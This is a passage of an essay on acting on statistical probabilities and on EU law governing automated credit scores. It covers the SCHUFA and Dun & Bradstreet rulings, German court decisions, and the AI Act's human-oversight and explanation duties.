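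### Checking and accusing at the same probability

Suppose ten patients had the same operation. The manufacturer of the clips that closed their blood vessels reports that eight of the ten clips were faulty and will have leaked, but nobody recorded which patient got which clip. Each patient therefore has an 80% probability of internal bleeding, a statistic as bare as the share of buses. The doctor should scan all ten, because 80% is far above her threshold for ordering a scan. Two scans will find nothing, but she hasn't wronged those two patients by relying on a statistic.

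Suppose ten nurses used the same drug cabinet one night. A count the next morning shows that eight of them each took a dose of fentanyl without recording it, but not which eight, so each nurse is 80% likely to have stolen drugs. If the manager dismisses all ten, he will be right about eight, and two will lose their jobs for something they didn't do.

The two cases differ partly because dismissing an innocent nurse is much worse than scanning a healthy patient. The manager's threshold for dismissal might therefore be 95%, and no evidence of any kind that is only 80% reliable would meet it. To remove this difference, suppose that the penalty is only a written warning, and that the manager would give one on the word of a colleague who is right in 80% of such cases. His threshold is then no higher than 80%, so it seems that, by the formula, he should warn all ten. If people respond as Wells's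 jurors did, most would still refuse to.

They would have good reasons. If staff learn that everyone who works on a suspicious night gets a warning, a nurse gains nothing by being honest, like John outside the stadium. She also can't defend herself, because the figure doesn't refer to anything she did. Both harms come from a policy of punishing people on such evidence, so a manager who considers only the harm of one mistaken warning will miss them. If he counted them, he would need a higher probability to act on statistics than to act on testimony, even if he gave knowledge no special value. Those who agree with Buchak would add that a warning expresses blame, and that he has no grounds to believe any particular nurse is guilty.

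The same 80% is ample reason for him to audit all ten nurses' records and ask each of them what happened, because an audit does little harm to an innocent nurse. Thomson makes a comparable argument about knowledge. The more a listener would lose by relying on a falsehood, compared with ignoring a truth, the surer a speaker must be of having a guarantee before saying "I know." Enoch and colleagues likewise say that statistical evidence may not be suspicious when people use it to take precautions or allocate resources.

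An action can do harm even when it is called a check. Armed officers were supposedly checking a report at Kenwood High School, and a child-protection visit can feel like an accusation to the family. The important questions are how the action affects someone who turns out to be innocent and whether it treats her as guilty before anyone has investigated.

Suppose drug-monitoring software gives one nurse an 80% probability of theft. If the score comes from doses she took out and never accounted for, proper records would have kept it low, and she can answer it by explaining what happened to each dose. If it comes from her department, night shifts and years of service, she is in the same position as the ten nurses at the cabinet. The doctor could order scans without knowing where the 80% came from, but the manager has to find out before he accuses anyone, and the nurse needs to know to defend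 herself. If the software doesn't show where the score came from, he should audit her records and base any accusation on what he finds.

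## The SCHUFA rulings: when a score handed to a human counts as the decision

A nurse whose manager suspects her because of an 80% score needs to know where the score came from. European Union law sometimes gives her a right to find out, and that right can depend on how heavily the manager relied on the score. The main rulings on this come from disputes about credit.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, is a private company that gives lenders, landlords and phone companies a score for how likely a customer is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrets and refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one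 counted. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse. When the commissioner rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21.

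### Why the probability was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and have a human step in.

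SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision. The CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability that someone will repay. No one disputed that the calculation was automated. The court also held that the probability affected OQ significantly, even though a lender still had to act on it, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing a probability is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

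The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The lender couldn't have explained the score to her either, because the recipient of a score generally doesn't know how the agency reached it.

The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts, to check whether a German statute validly authorised such scoring. Munich's higher regional court took the view, in a notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal, that the GDPR requires judges to weigh the interests in each case and doesn't justify a general ban (OLG München, 2025).

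### When a lender draws strongly on a score

SCHUFA might send the same score to a bank that refuses every applicant who scores below 90% and to another whose staff read the whole application before deciding. Calculating the score counts as a decision in the first case but perhaps not in the second. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how loan officers at each bank use the score.

Guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a bank can't meet the requirement just by adopting a rule that staff have the final word.

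The refusal rate that persuaded the Wiesbaden court measures how often decisions agree with the score, which is imperfect evidence of how much the score influences them. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants whose scores are below its cut-off, a rate of 98%. If its officers would have refused 190 of those 196 after reading the applications alone, the score changed the outcome in only six cases. If they would have refused 80, it changed the outcome in 116.

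Cases where the score and the rest of the application conflict are more informative. If a bank almost always refuses people with low scores and good incomes, it is drawing strongly on the score. If SCHUFA deletes a wrong entry and the bank then lends to someone it had refused, on the same income, the score was probably decisive. Computer logs might show how long officers spent on each application and whether they opened anything besides the score.

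A bank might also rely on the score only when it is low, refusing nearly all of those applicants but examining the others carefully. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned low scores, which are the ones people most need explained.

### Proof in the national courts

An applicant can't get most of this evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in October 2026, in four cases described in Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a higher court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose how heavily it weighted the factors. The federal court overturned those orders because the Dresden judges hadn't checked whether the scores had seriously affected anyone, and it sent the cases back for them to check.

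The claimants must prove that a score was decisive, but the federal court made this much easier, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). They need to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) notes that SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption, and advises applicants to keep the rejection letter and get SCHUFA's record of which scores it sent, to whom and when.

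The fact that a refusal follows a score is weak evidence that the score caused it. If a bank requests a score for every application, every refusal follows a score, including those that had nothing to do with it. The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. SCHUFA can ask the bank, its customer, why it refused the loan, whereas the applicant has no access to the bank's files.

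The lawyer Beata Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weighs the factors only after a score has harmed them. Someone about to look for a flat can't learn what might keep her from getting one. She can still ask to see her data, which should reveal a wrong entry, though not how much it affects her score. But Hubrig writes that SCHUFA's answers to such requests left out an archive of millions of outdated records, which journalists uncovered in July 2026. SCHUFA said it needed the archive to develop its scores, and in October promised to include it in its answers.

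Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applies a similar test (VwGH, 2026). It accepts that an automated credit assessment affects someone seriously enough if it plays a decisive role in a third party's decision about them.

### What the refused person must be told

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman known as CK. An Austrian phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result she wanted explained.

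The Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula and the value the agency had assigned her for each factor. To let CK check these, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose a year of scores it had calculated by the same rule.

The CJEU set a different standard. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. CK also had a right to contest the decision, which she couldn't use properly without understanding the reasons for it.

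The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might write, "Your score was 88%. Without the missed payment recorded in March, it would have been 94%." An applicant who paid on time in March would then know what to challenge. Counterfactual explanations like this did little for participants in the pretrial experiment, but they were judging strangers, whereas a refused applicant knows things about her own life that the agency may have got wrong.

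However, the agency chooses which changes to describe, and it could pick one she can't make, such as being ten years older. It also may not know the lender's cut-off, and then it can't tell her whether 94% would have been enough.

A short explanation is harder to check than a formula, and CK had good reason to want to check. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown her, the agency had to explain the difference. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information, such as a formula, to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much of it, if any, the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance like this.

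National courts have begun to decide how detailed an explanation must be. A Bavarian court, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that an agency must explain which data affected the result, how, and with what weight. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), SCHUFA's letters to the four German claimants contained tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities of payment and referred them to further information online, but did not give the reasons for the numbers. The Federal Court of Justice considered the letters inadequate for anyone who has the right to an explanation.

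A new German law takes effect on 20 November 2026. *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026) reports that agencies will have to explain the criteria that most influence a score if the score decisively influences a company's decision. Reuters reports that the duty will apply even if the outcome is favourable. Both may be right, because a score can also be decisive when a bank grants a loan. Hubrig doubts that the law will change much, because an applicant may still have to show that the score was decisive.

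SCHUFA has also made its score simpler. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026) describes a new version, introduced in March 2026, that adds up points for 12 criteria instead of using about 250 pieces of data. Consumers can recalculate it themselves. But the score is no longer a percentage, so a lender has to know how often people with a given number of points repay.

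### What the AI Act asks of makers and employers

The two rulings protect the person being scored, while the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also deals with the person who uses the score. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including software that assesses creditworthiness or monitors employees' behaviour.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The article has no matching warning about trusting a system too little.

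Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system performs.

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles someone to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects her. She can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision needn't be fully automated, so this right could help an applicant whose loan officer gave the score some weight but not enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. But her explanation comes from the lender, which can tell her how it used the score and probably not why the score was low. She may need the GDPR to find that out.

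The EU postponed the high-risk duties shortly before most of them were due to start. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives one new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and a later one for AI built into regulated products. Credit assessment is in the first group and medical devices are in the second (National Law Review, 2026).

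| Article | Credit, employment and other listed uses | Medical devices and other regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 14: design for oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26: duties of the deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86: explanation to the person affected | Open to argument | Not covered, unless the use is also listed |

Articles 14 and 26 are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the amendment postponed only the high-risk chapter, Article 86 already applies. But a bank could argue that the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so it can't take effect until the high-risk rules do. An applicant would therefore be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

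Article 22 could change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, and that the proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

### Whether an overseer can do the job

Appointing a human overseer does little good if she can't tell when the system is wrong, and the experiments on explanations suggest that showing her the system's reasons may not be enough to help her tell. A warning about automation bias doesn't give a loan officer more time or any information that the model lacks. Her presence may even harm applicants if the bank can point to her as proof that a human decided.

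The Act divides responsibility among the bank officer, the system's maker and her employer. The maker has to build a system that she can question, and her employer has to give her the training and authority to question it. Both can make a large difference, as with the students' button for checking alarms and the Kenwood reviewers' authority to cancel an alert. If a bank expects an officer to approve a score every minute, the bank is more to blame for the errors than she is.

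This is a good answer to who is responsible, but it doesn't show that oversight works. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to measure whether its overseers improve on the system's decisions. A bank could learn much of this by hiding the score in a random sample of applications, as researchers have proposed for bail hearings. The difference in refusal rates between the two groups would also show how strongly the officers draw on the score, which a court needs to know under Article 22. A bank that suspects its officers just follow the score may therefore prefer not to run the test.
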